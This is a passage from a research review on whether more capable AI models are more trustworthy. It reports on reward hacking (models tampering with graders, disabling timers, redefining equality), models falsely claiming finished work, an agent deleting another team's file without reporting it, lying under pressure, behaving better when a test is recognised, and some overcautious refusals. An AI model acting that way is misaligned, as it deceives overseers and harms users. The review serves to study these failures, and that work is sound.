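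This correlation is based on three reasoning models, one of which is derived from another. The divergence also grows with the length of the output because it is summed over tokens. If each token is on average 0.3 units more probable under the model than under the baseline, the divergence after 1,000 tokens is 300. A reasoning model that writes long working can therefore have a large divergence even if its final answers hardly change.

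Drift also doesn't show whether a model's behaviour has improved or worsened. Safety training moves a model away from its starting point too, so a model that learned to refuse every harmful request would show plenty of drift. Kini and colleagues call their analysis diagnostic, not causal. A high drift figure is a good reason to test a model's behaviour again, but it can't replace the test. To show that drift causes the losses, researchers would have to limit it on sensitive prompts during training and see whether the losses shrink.

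### The safety tax

Conversely, safety training can weaken a model's reasoning, a loss known as an alignment tax. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an imitation-trained reasoning model, on one of two sets of 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. One set, DirectRefusal, had a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. The other, SafeChain, had long reasoning about each question.

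| Model | Reasoning accuracy (average of three tests) | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, instruction-tuned | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Here the model gained reasoning ability and lost safety in the same step, so this is better evidence of a trade-off than the headline comparison in Kini and colleagues' study. DirectRefusal then removed almost all the harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points and removed about half of the harmful answers.

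The harm measure is broad, since the automatic judge flagged as harmful an answer that translated an English swear word into Spanish. The loss in reasoning performance from safety training also varied. Training on SafeChain lowered the score of DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model on graduate-level science questions by only 1 point, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data. But it reduced the share of harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

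Huang and colleagues say the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers do reasoning training and safety training one after the other, because each stage leaves out what the other was meant to teach. For example, five passes through questions that are all answered with the same short reasoning and a refusal don't train a model to keep reasoning carefully about physics.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains for safety and reasoning together. At each step, the method calculates one change to the weights that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the safety change. For example, if the reasoning change is (1, 0) and the safety change is (−1, 2), the −1 would undo progress in reasoning, so the safety change becomes (0, 2).

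They also split the safety reward into four parts: whether the reasoning assesses the risk, whether both the reasoning and the answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer is useful. In tests on models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, safety improved and needless refusals fell without a loss of general reasoning ability. The mathematical guarantee covers only small steps and the reasoning problems in the training mix. Another language model gives the safety scores, so the model being trained could learn to exploit that grader's mistakes.

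Other researchers have reduced the safety tax with simpler methods. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes some that use shorter safety reasoning and others that freeze the weights most important for reasoning.

### Teaching a model to reason about safety rules

Reasoning can also make a model safer if developers give it something relevant to reason about. In RLHF, the people or models that grade answers may follow written rules, but the trained model never sees them and has to infer them from the grades. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series reasoning models the rules themselves:

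1. OpenAI trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gave a model risky requests along with the relevant safety rules, collected answers whose reasoning referred to the rules, and then deleted the rules from the prompts.
3. It fine-tuned the model on these examples, so that the model learned to recall the rules without seeing them.
4. It used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with a reward model that could see the rules.

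In one example, a user asked in a simple cipher how to pay for a pornographic website without the police finding out. The o1 model decoded the message, noticed that the cipher was an attempt to get around its rules, and refused. Its decoding ability exposed o1 to a trick that a weaker model might have been unable to read, but also let o1 recognise the trick.

According to OpenAI, o1 was better than GPT-4o at resisting attempts to bypass its rules and also refused fewer harmless requests. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, since the two models differed in other ways too. But it shows that a developer can make a model that is both strong at reasoning and safer. Zhang and colleagues' RESA similarly trains image models to reason about risks.

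Teaching a model rules can still make it too cautious. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), a model trained to deliberate over safety policies refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed", while a model trained to assess the user's intent answered it.

OpenAI later used the same approach against covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that training models to reason about rules against scheming cut the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Some serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised that they were being tested.

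Open models give some further support. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 of them and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. OpenAI had trained two of these using deliberative alignment. The paper also found that distillation and other later training may weaken safety, so the ability to reason isn't enough on its own to keep a model safe.

### Why reasoning models cheat on automatic tests

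Reinforcement learning on checked answers can also teach a model to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a fast program. The model instead wrote code that found the correct answer in the grader's memory and disabled the timer. In another task, it redefined "equal" so that any output would match the correct one.

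The GRPO formula explains why training can encourage this. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a very hard programming problem. Seven are honest and fail, and one edits the tests and passes. The cheating attempt scores about +2.6 and each honest one about −0.4, so training makes cheating more likely. More generally, training favours cheating whenever cheating passes the check more often than honest work does. On harder problems, honest work passes less often, but editing a test file may be no harder.

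*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) makes a similar argument about science questions. If only the final answer counts, guessing and then checking the guess always beats giving up. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" create the same incentive to bluff.

METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks and in about 30% of runs on a second set, RE-Bench. The RE-Bench tasks may have been harder, and o3 could read the whole scoring program. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans fitted what the user wanted, it answered "no" every time. The cheating was therefore a failure of disposition. Telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect on one task, and o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt described the work as research with real consequences.

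Punishing the cheating that a monitor catches also rewards cheating that it misses. METR reports that OpenAI saw this happen in training, and recommends using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring program and then fixing them. DeepSeek chose not to grade reasoning with a neural reward model because such models are easy to exploit. Rule-based checkers can fail too. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found that models learned to satisfy the checker in logic problems without doing the intended reasoning.

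### Has cheating become less common?

No single test has tracked cheating throughout 2025 and 2026, so the trend is uncertain. Newer models seem to respond better to instructions than o3 did. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in games with built-in opportunities to cheat. Telling them to follow the rules reduced cheating but didn't end it. The models generally cheated more as difficulty rose, and those that could remember earlier games tended to keep cheating once they had started.

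In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described frequent cheating by Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on very hard tasks with little supervision. The models also often claimed to have finished work when they hadn't, although Opus 4.6 did this less. The essay draws mainly on one researcher's experience, and its author expects fewer of these problems in typical programming work. By December 2026, the security company Gray Swan was finding cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8% in different models, so some developers have made cheating rare, at least on the tasks Gray Swan tests.

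Redwood Research gives about a 70% chance that the problems it saw will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks. It expects similar behaviour to persist on work that even experts find hard to check, and attributes this to poor grading of such work during training.

### Reasoning itself, or what the training leaves out?

Two experiments with a simple number game help separate these explanations. Models had to combine a few numbers to reach a target, but they could also pass by editing the test file. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), some models first learned from example solutions, about 1% of which involved cheating. During later reinforcement learning, the larger ones came to cheat nearly 100% of the time, and the cheating spread to other programming tasks. Models that hadn't seen the examples didn't end up this way. Both groups were rewarded for passing the same faulty test, so whether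 training on checked answers makes cheating take over depends on what the model has already learned.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) started with even worse demonstrations, 10% of which involved cheating. The researchers kept the automatic test but added a second reward for solutions that resembled the demonstrations, since most of these were honest. The resulting model rarely cheated and was almost as accurate as one rewarded only for genuine solutions.

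These results fit the evidence on refusals. Models became less safe when training rewarded only reasoning, reasoned worse when it rewarded only refusals, and could keep both abilities when it included both. The losses therefore seem to come mainly from what training leaves out. That is encouraging where developers can write down the missing part, as OpenAI did with its safety rules. But for research or strategic advice that experts can't reliably judge, nobody yet knows how to design a reward that is always easier to earn by doing honest work than by faking it convincingly.

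## Do more capable models score higher on tests of trustworthiness?

More capable models score higher on some tests of trustworthiness and lower on a few, while on others capability makes little difference. This matters to people choosing between finished models, even though a developer can make a single model both better at reasoning and safer by including safety in training.

### Turning capability into one number

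*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared models on both kinds of test. It first collected scores for 26 chat models and 27 base models, which are pretrained models without later fine-tuning, on 12 tests of ordinary ability, such as school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. It then rescaled the scores on each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that tests with widely scattered scores wouldn't count for more than the others.

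Next they combined the tests using principal component analysis. If *B*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s rescaled score on test *j*, the method finds the weights *w*ⱼ that make the sums

*C*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*B*ᵢⱼ

vary as much as possible between models, while the squares of the weights add up to 1. With only two tests on which the same models tend to do well, each weight would be about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41, and a model that was above average on one and equally far below on the other would score 0.

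In the real data, this number accounted for 71% of the variation among chat models. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model from Mistral, scored highest, at 4.85, and the tiny Qwen1.5 0.5B scored lowest, at −7.56.

The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and compared the rankings using the Spearman correlation. If there are no ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)],

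where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models came in the same order on both tests except that the top two swapped places, ρ would be 0.9. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

### Which safety tests track capability

Scores on about half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability. The table shows some of the results for chat models, with every test scored so that higher means safer. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 0.40 low.

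| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Matching common moral judgments | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Understanding sentences chosen to fool earlier models | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving helpful replies in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotypes | 0.29 |
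| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's stated view | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −0.88 |

These figures are imprecise. Even if all 26 models were independent, a measured correlation of 0.40 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.69. They aren't independent, since eight of them are versions of Qwen1.5. The results at the top and bottom of the table are fairly secure, but those in the middle could easily change with a different set of models.

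WMDP is a special case because models score as safer when they answer fewer questions about hazardous topics correctly, so a more capable model almost has to do worse. The score doesn't measure how readily a model would share hazardous information.

Ren and colleagues suggest that the ethics tests differ because ETHICS measures knowledge, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how a model tends to behave. This resembles the difference between competence and disposition failures. More capable models knew more about what people consider right but were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The researchers warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each test, which seems wise because small changes in a test can reverse the result.

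On BBQ, a test of social bias, the correlation between capability and score depends heavily on the wording of the questions. In one version, a question might mention two people without saying which of them did something, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The correlation for this version was −0.37. In the other version, the text includes the missing fact, and the correlation was 0.77, presumably because a model can succeed just by reading carefully.

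The correlation with capability also depends on how answers are scored. When chat models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA, the correlation was 0.73 if answers had to be both true and informative, but 0.33 if a refusal to comment also counted as truthful.

Calibration gives the clearest example. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and what turns out to be true. If a model says it is *c* confident and is right with probability *p*, its score for that answer is

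(*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The Brier score, where lower is better, is the sum of two terms. The first is the error in a model's confidence, and the second shrinks as the model approaches perfect accuracy. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time has no error in its confidence, but it scores 0.24. A model that is 85% confident and right 95% of the time scores much better, at 0.0575, even though its confidence is off by 10 points. Among chat models, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU. For a measure based only on the first term, the correlation was 0.20.

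### The charge of safetywashing

Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting an improvement in capability as progress in safety. For example, a company might train a larger model with the same methods as before and announce its higher TruthfulQA score as a safety achievement, even though the gain would have come from more computing power anyway. As a real example, the researchers cite Google DeepMind, which reported results on the easier version of BBQ as a safety result even though the test's creators had included that version only for comparison.

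Companies have an obvious reason to do this when the public or regulators are watching, and researchers can have one too if funders favour safety work. Ren and colleagues add that people often label research as safety research just because a safety team did it. They recommend that anyone proposing a new safety test report its correlation with capability, and that safety researchers concentrate on problems that making models larger won't solve on its own.

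The charge is mostly about who deserves credit for the improvement, and it is compatible with the cross-model claim. A nurse who gets fewer wrong doses from a model benefits whether the improvement came from a safety team or a bigger computer. The high correlations are some of the best evidence that capability and certain kinds of trustworthiness go together. The charge matters more when someone is deciding how to spend a safety budget. It also matters more when someone is reading a company's safety report to find out whether its model flatters users or helps criminals, because improved scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA wouldn't answer that.

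A test that correlates strongly with capability can still be useful for comparing models. The squared correlation for ETHICS is 0.68, so capability leaves about a third of the variation in ranks unexplained. Two equally capable models could therefore rank noticeably differently on ETHICS.

### Did capability cause the higher scores?

More capable models tend to be newer and to have had more separate safety work, which could explain some of these correlations, as it could for the image-trained models. Safety work could also change the negative correlations. For example, the correlation for WMDP could become positive if developers began removing knowledge about weapons from their best models. The coefficients describe one group of models from one period, and Ren and colleagues recommend checking them again as training methods change.

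Base models offer a partial way to separate the explanations, because they haven't been through safety fine-tuning.

| Test | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| ETHICS | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Sycophancy | −0.66 | −0.67 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | −0.79 | −0.31 |

Most of the correlation between capability and scores on TruthfulQA and ETHICS already appears in base models, so later safety training can't be the main reason for it. The correlation may also come partly from developers choosing better pretraining data for their stronger models. For tests that depend heavily on knowledge, capability is plausibly the cause.

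On tests of refusal, however, more capable base models were much more likely to comply with a disguised harmful request, probably because they were better at following instructions of any kind. This relationship was far weaker among chat models, apparently because fine-tuning offset much of the effect. A good refusal rate in a strong model therefore reflects its developer's fine-tuning more than its capability.

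The result for sycophancy may already be out of date. All the models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* later compared 17 models and found that greater scale made them more resistant to sycophancy.

### Knowing the truth and telling it

A TruthfulQA score depends on both a model's knowledge and its honesty. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure the two separately. They first ask a model neutral questions to find out what it treats as true, then put it in a situation that gives it a reason to say something different.

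MASK measures honesty by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts the answer it gives when asked neutrally. For example, a model might state in reply to a neutral question that a certain medicine was recalled. If it then denies the recall when prompted to act as the manufacturer's press officer answering a journalist, MASK counts the denial as a lie. Accuracy is judged separately, by comparing the neutral answer with the facts, so a model that sincerely repeats a myth is inaccurate but honest.

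According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), MASK has more than 1,500 examples of six kinds. Some pressure a model to deny a widely known fact or one it was given in confidence. Others test whether it will stand by an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a draft that contains false claims, or write disinformation on request.

Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate on MASK but not more honest. Most leading models did well on standard tests of truthfulness but still lied readily under pressure. In the arithmetic at the start, *k* (the share of questions to which a model knows the answer) rose with size, but *d* (the share of those it answers wrongly anyway) did not fall.

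Whether users are better off with the larger model depends on whether they care more about total errors or about lies. Suppose the share of questions a model knows the answer to (*k*) rises from 60% to 90%, while the share of those it lies about under pressure (*d*) stays at 30%. Total errors fall from 58% to 37%, so the larger model is right more often even under pressure. But lies rise from 18% of all answers to 27%, because the model knows more answers it can lie about.

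MASK has a weakness as a measure of honesty, because a model that writes false claims at a user's request isn't necessarily deceiving that user. Novelists and teachers sometimes have good reasons to ask for such text. More capable models may be better at playing an assigned role, and some of what MASK counts as lying could be role-playing. The press officer example is harder to excuse, since the journalist would be misinformed.

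The paper also reports that fairly simple methods, including direct changes to a model's internal activity, made models more honest. So honesty isn't necessarily hard to improve, even though the way these developers made their models larger hadn't improved it.

### Wrong answers in place of no answers

A model that gains knowledge can also get worse in another way, by becoming less willing to admit ignorance. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues documented this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They gave models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families questions of varying difficulty on topics including addition, anagrams, geography and science, and classified each reply as correct, wrong or avoiding the question.

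The larger and more heavily fine-tuned models answered more questions correctly. But they avoided far fewer questions, and often gave a plausible wrong answer where an earlier model would have given none. People who checked the answers missed many of the errors.

An invented example shows why this could matter. Suppose an old model answers 30% of questions correctly and 20% wrongly, and avoids the other half. A new one answers 60% correctly and 35% wrongly, and avoids 5%. The new model gives twice as many correct answers, and its answers are slightly more likely to be right (63% against 60%). But a user who can't spot errors receives 35 wrong answers per hundred questions, up from 20.

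Later models show that greater capability doesn't have to lead to this. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half the questions and made far fewer errors than the older o4-mini, which almost never declined. Zhou and colleagues were right about the models they tested, but developers had little reason to reward an honest "I don't know" when they built those models.

### A turning point in model size?

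Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that feedback training cost small models some of their capability but not large ones. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, reports a similar divide in how truthfulness changes with size. The paper covers 63 base models from 16 families and compares their scores on HellaSwag, a common-sense test that Amin uses to represent reasoning, and TruthfulQA's MC1 version. For two neighbouring sizes in the same family, the main measure is

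γ = change in TruthfulQA score / change in HellaSwag score.

A negative γ means truthfulness fell as reasoning improved, and a positive γ means both rose. From the 1-billion- to the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo, for example, the HellaSwag score rose by 13.9 points while the TruthfulQA score stayed at 31.1%, so γ was zero.

In the Pythia family, which has eight models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the two scores moved in almost perfectly opposite directions (*r* = −0.989). Among Llama, Falcon and OPT models above 7 billion parameters, they rose together, with a correlation above 0.78. Amin concludes that each family has a turning point, estimated at 0.12 billion parameters for OPT, 1.7 billion for BLOOM and 7 billion for Falcon. The Phi and Qwen3 families, whose developers selected their training data more carefully, had no negative phase.

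The negative phase is close to what Lin and colleagues predicted in 2021. A model scores well on HellaSwag by finding the most plausible continuation of a passage, but on TruthfulQA the most plausible continuation is often a popular myth. So a small model that gets better at finding plausible continuations should improve on HellaSwag and get worse on TruthfulQA. A larger or better-trained model may also learn to tell when a passage calls for facts.

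It is less clear that there is a sharp turning point, for several reasons:

- TruthfulQA is the only measure of truthfulness, and its MC1 version has the shortcuts described earlier.
- Most families have few models. Falcon has three, which gives only two values of γ. TruthfulQA's sampling error can also easily give a small difference between two models the wrong sign.
- Amin puts Pythia's turning point at 3.5 billion parameters, but the 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, beyond the largest Pythia model. A correlation of −0.989 across the whole family also leaves little room for a phase in which both scores rise.
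- Amin sorts models into phases by the sign of γ and then reports a correlation of 0.71 within the positive phase. Some of that correlation comes from the sorting.

Amin also argues that dividing both scores by a model's width (the length of its internal vectors) removes the conflict. In all five families tested this way, the correlation became strongly positive, and in Pythia it went from −0.989 to +0.963.

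But division alone can produce this. Suppose a small model scores 30 on HellaSwag and 25 on TruthfulQA, and a model ten times as wide scores 60 and 22. The scores moved in opposite directions, but dividing the second model's scores by ten gives 6 and 2.2, so both appear to have fallen. Amin concedes that dividing by a shared, growing number can create a spurious correlation, and offers other evidence from inside the models. For example, giving the 1-billion-parameter Pythia a wider output layer made its internal representations of reasoning and truthfulness more alike. That is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the model answered more truthfully.

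Among 34 frontier models from ten companies, Amin finds a correlation of +0.72 between scores on SWE-bench, a programming test, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This shows that models good at one difficult kind of work tend to be good at another, but it isn't evidence about truthfulness.

The better-supported finding is that size alone doesn't determine how truthful a model is. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models of about 1.5 billion parameters differed greatly on one of Amin's internal measures (0.025 against 0.830), although Amin can't separate the effect of better data from other changes between the generations. If models of similar size can differ this much, it is too simple to say that larger models are either more or less truthful.

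### How much do current models differ?

By late 2026, all the leading models were far more capable than any model in the comparisons above, but their behavior still differed considerably in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched that December. If capability mainly determined trustworthiness, they should have behaved fairly similarly. One of the tracker's tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

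Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, counts a model as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

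| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small gaps in this table may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the model might not be much worse than Astra. But chance can't explain why Grok 4.7 cheated more than 60 times as often as Astra, and a difference in capability is unlikely to explain it either. The more likely explanation is what each developer rewarded, checked and corrected during training.

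The models' ranking also changes with the type of failure. Seven OpenAI and Anthropic models cheated less than any of Google's. Yet Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. If a single quality such as capability explained both results, the models would tend to rank in the same order on both tests.

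Capability may still help indirectly. Opus 5.5 cheated less than Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model that understands a task better may have less need to cheat, or may better understand what the user would object to. But each new release also brings new safety training, so these comparisons, like those between chat models in 2024, can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of that training.

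*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gives more direct evidence. It tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate was 33.0% with ordinary instructions and fell to 8.5% when the prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. Only the instructions changed, so the models' capability can't account for the drop. However, four models cheated more under some of the stricter prompts.

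In the same experiment, the models passed an average of 41.5% of the tasks under ordinary instructions, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating can therefore make a model look more capable than it is, which makes it harder to tell how capability and trustworthiness are related.

Other testers have found cheating too. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated when the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. UK AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the model it uses to detect cheating may miss some cases. Anthropic similarly says of its own audits that a model may seem better behaved partly because testers haven't found the situation that would make it misbehave.

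A highly capable model may also notice that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which its author calls very tentative, in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% against 53%). Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the line, so some of the improvement may be real. But if stronger models behave better mainly when they recognise a test, their scores will overstate how trustworthy they are in ordinary use.

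## Has reliability kept pace with ability?

Gray Swan's cheating rates compare models at a single moment, so they can't show whether trustworthiness improves as fast as capability from one generation of models to the next. The most detailed measurements of that change concern reliability, which can differ between equally accurate models. Suppose two AI booking agents each get 90% of requests right, but one always fails on trips with a stopover and the other fails at random. A travel company using the first agent can send trips with stopovers to its human staff, but it couldn't predict which requests the second would get wrong.

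### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applied ideas from aviation, nuclear power and car safety to AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that take several steps, such as searching the web and reading files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and pays refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

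Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with 20% probability. After each attempt, they asked the agent how confident it was, and GPT-4o checked the record for rule violations, such as refunding more than the customer had paid.

This produced twelve scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists them for every agent. The table averages them over the five least accurate agents, the middle five and the five most accurate.

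| Measure | What earns a high score | Least accurate | Middle | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | Completing the task | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Consistency: outcome | Same result on every run | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Consistency: types of action | Similar mix of actions | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Consistency: order of actions | Similar sequence | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Consistency: resources | Similar cost and time | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
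| Robustness: faults | Coping with broken tools | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Robustness: formats | Coping with rearranged data | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Robustness: wording | Coping with rephrased requests | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Predictability: calibration | Confidence that matches the success rate | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Predictability: discrimination | More confidence in successes than in failures | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
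| Predictability: Brier score | Confidence close to the actual results | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Safety: compliance | Breaking no rules | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Safety: severity | Less harm when a rule is broken | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| **Overall reliability** | | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The overall score weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally, and uses only the Brier score for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

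The table sorts agents by accuracy, which rises by 44 points from lowest to highest, while overall reliability rises by only 0.12. The researchers describe much the same pattern over time. Calibration and safety improved noticeably from older models to newer ones, but consistency and discrimination improved little.

On GAIA, accuracy rose by about 0.21 a year and reliability by only 0.03, according to causaLens' *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, a company blog post about the preprint. *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging* (Kahn, 2026) also reports a sevenfold gap on one benchmark and a twofold gap on the other. Kahn gives the larger gap for customer service, but this looks like a mix-up, since the preprint reports the least improvement on GAIA.

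These yearly figures need some caution because the team later corrected the preprint. An error in the consistency formula had given an agent that succeeded in four of five runs a score of 0 instead of 0.36. Some agents could also find GAIA's answers in a file they could access or on websites that copied the test, which could have inflated their accuracy. Princeton reports that the trend held after it made the corrections and added newer models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were clearly more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

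### A better agent can look less consistent

If *p* is an agent's success rate on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)².

An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. One that succeeds half the time scores 0.

| Success rate on each task | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 1 |

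Suppose an agent's success rate on every task rises from 10% to 50%. It now completes five times as many tasks, but its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0. When its success rate reaches 90%, its consistency returns to 0.64, so a comparison of the oldest and newest versions would show accuracy up by 80 percentage points and consistency unchanged.

The measured scores follow this shape to some extent. The weakest agent, with 17% accuracy, has an outcome consistency of 0.80. Agents with around 50% accuracy score between 0.55 and 0.73, and four of the five most accurate score between 0.81 and 0.87. On GAIA alone, Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists a consistency of 0.84 for both an agent that gets 12.9% of the questions right and one that gets 79.2% right. The weaker agent is consistent mainly because it repeatedly gets the same questions wrong.

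Consistency doesn't have to dip in the middle. An agent could go from 10% to 50% by learning to solve some tasks every time while still failing the others every time, and its consistency would stay at 1. Real agents seem to master some tasks and succeed only sometimes on others. The middle five agents averaged a consistency of 0.67 over five runs. With a 50% chance of success on every task, they would have averaged about 0.2 (not 0, because some tasks would get mostly successes or mostly failures by chance).

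The formula therefore accounts for part of the measured lag, but probably not most of it. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score. Even if the five weakest agents had received no credit for it, overall reliability would have risen by 0.20 instead of 0.12, which is still less than half the rise in accuracy.

### Which improvements are real?

Predictability has the opposite problem, since it can improve just because accuracy does, like the chat models' Brier scores in *Safetywashing*. An agent that always claims to be 90% confident would score 0.43 for calibration and 0.45 on the Brier measure at 33% accuracy. At 77% accuracy, it would score 0.87 and 0.81, although it would be no better at telling when it might be wrong. These gains are larger than the ones in the table. The Brier score also accounts for about 70% of the rise in overall reliability, so much of that rise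 may just reflect higher accuracy.

Some of the improvement in calibration seems real. On GAIA, one agent with 33% accuracy scores 0.81 for calibration, while the most accurate agent scores 0.79, so calibration can't depend on accuracy alone. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent Claude models were particularly good at matching their confidence to their success rate. On τ-bench, however, all the agents were badly overconfident.

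The fall in rule-breaking is easier to believe. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page reports that the model, released in 2024, broke at least one rule in 64% of τ-bench tasks. Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page reports 5% for the newer model. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to 60.3%, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.76 to 0.80. Higher accuracy probably explains some of the fall in violations, because some errors, such as charging a customer the wrong amount, both break a rule and fail the task.

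The lack of progress on discrimination is harder to attribute to how it is measured. The score is the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so random confidence ratings would give about 0.5 at any level of accuracy. On GAIA, the most accurate agent scores 0.57 and the least accurate 0.73. This may be because once an agent can do the easy tasks, its remaining failures are harder to predict, but that explanation doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

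Agents also chose similar actions from run to run but performed them in varying order, and the more accurate agents were hardly more consistent. This variation is a problem for an auditor who has to follow what the agent did, but it may be fine for someone who only needs the right answer. Sensitivity to wording affects all users, and agents handled rephrased requests less well than broken tools.

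### Getting easy questions right every time

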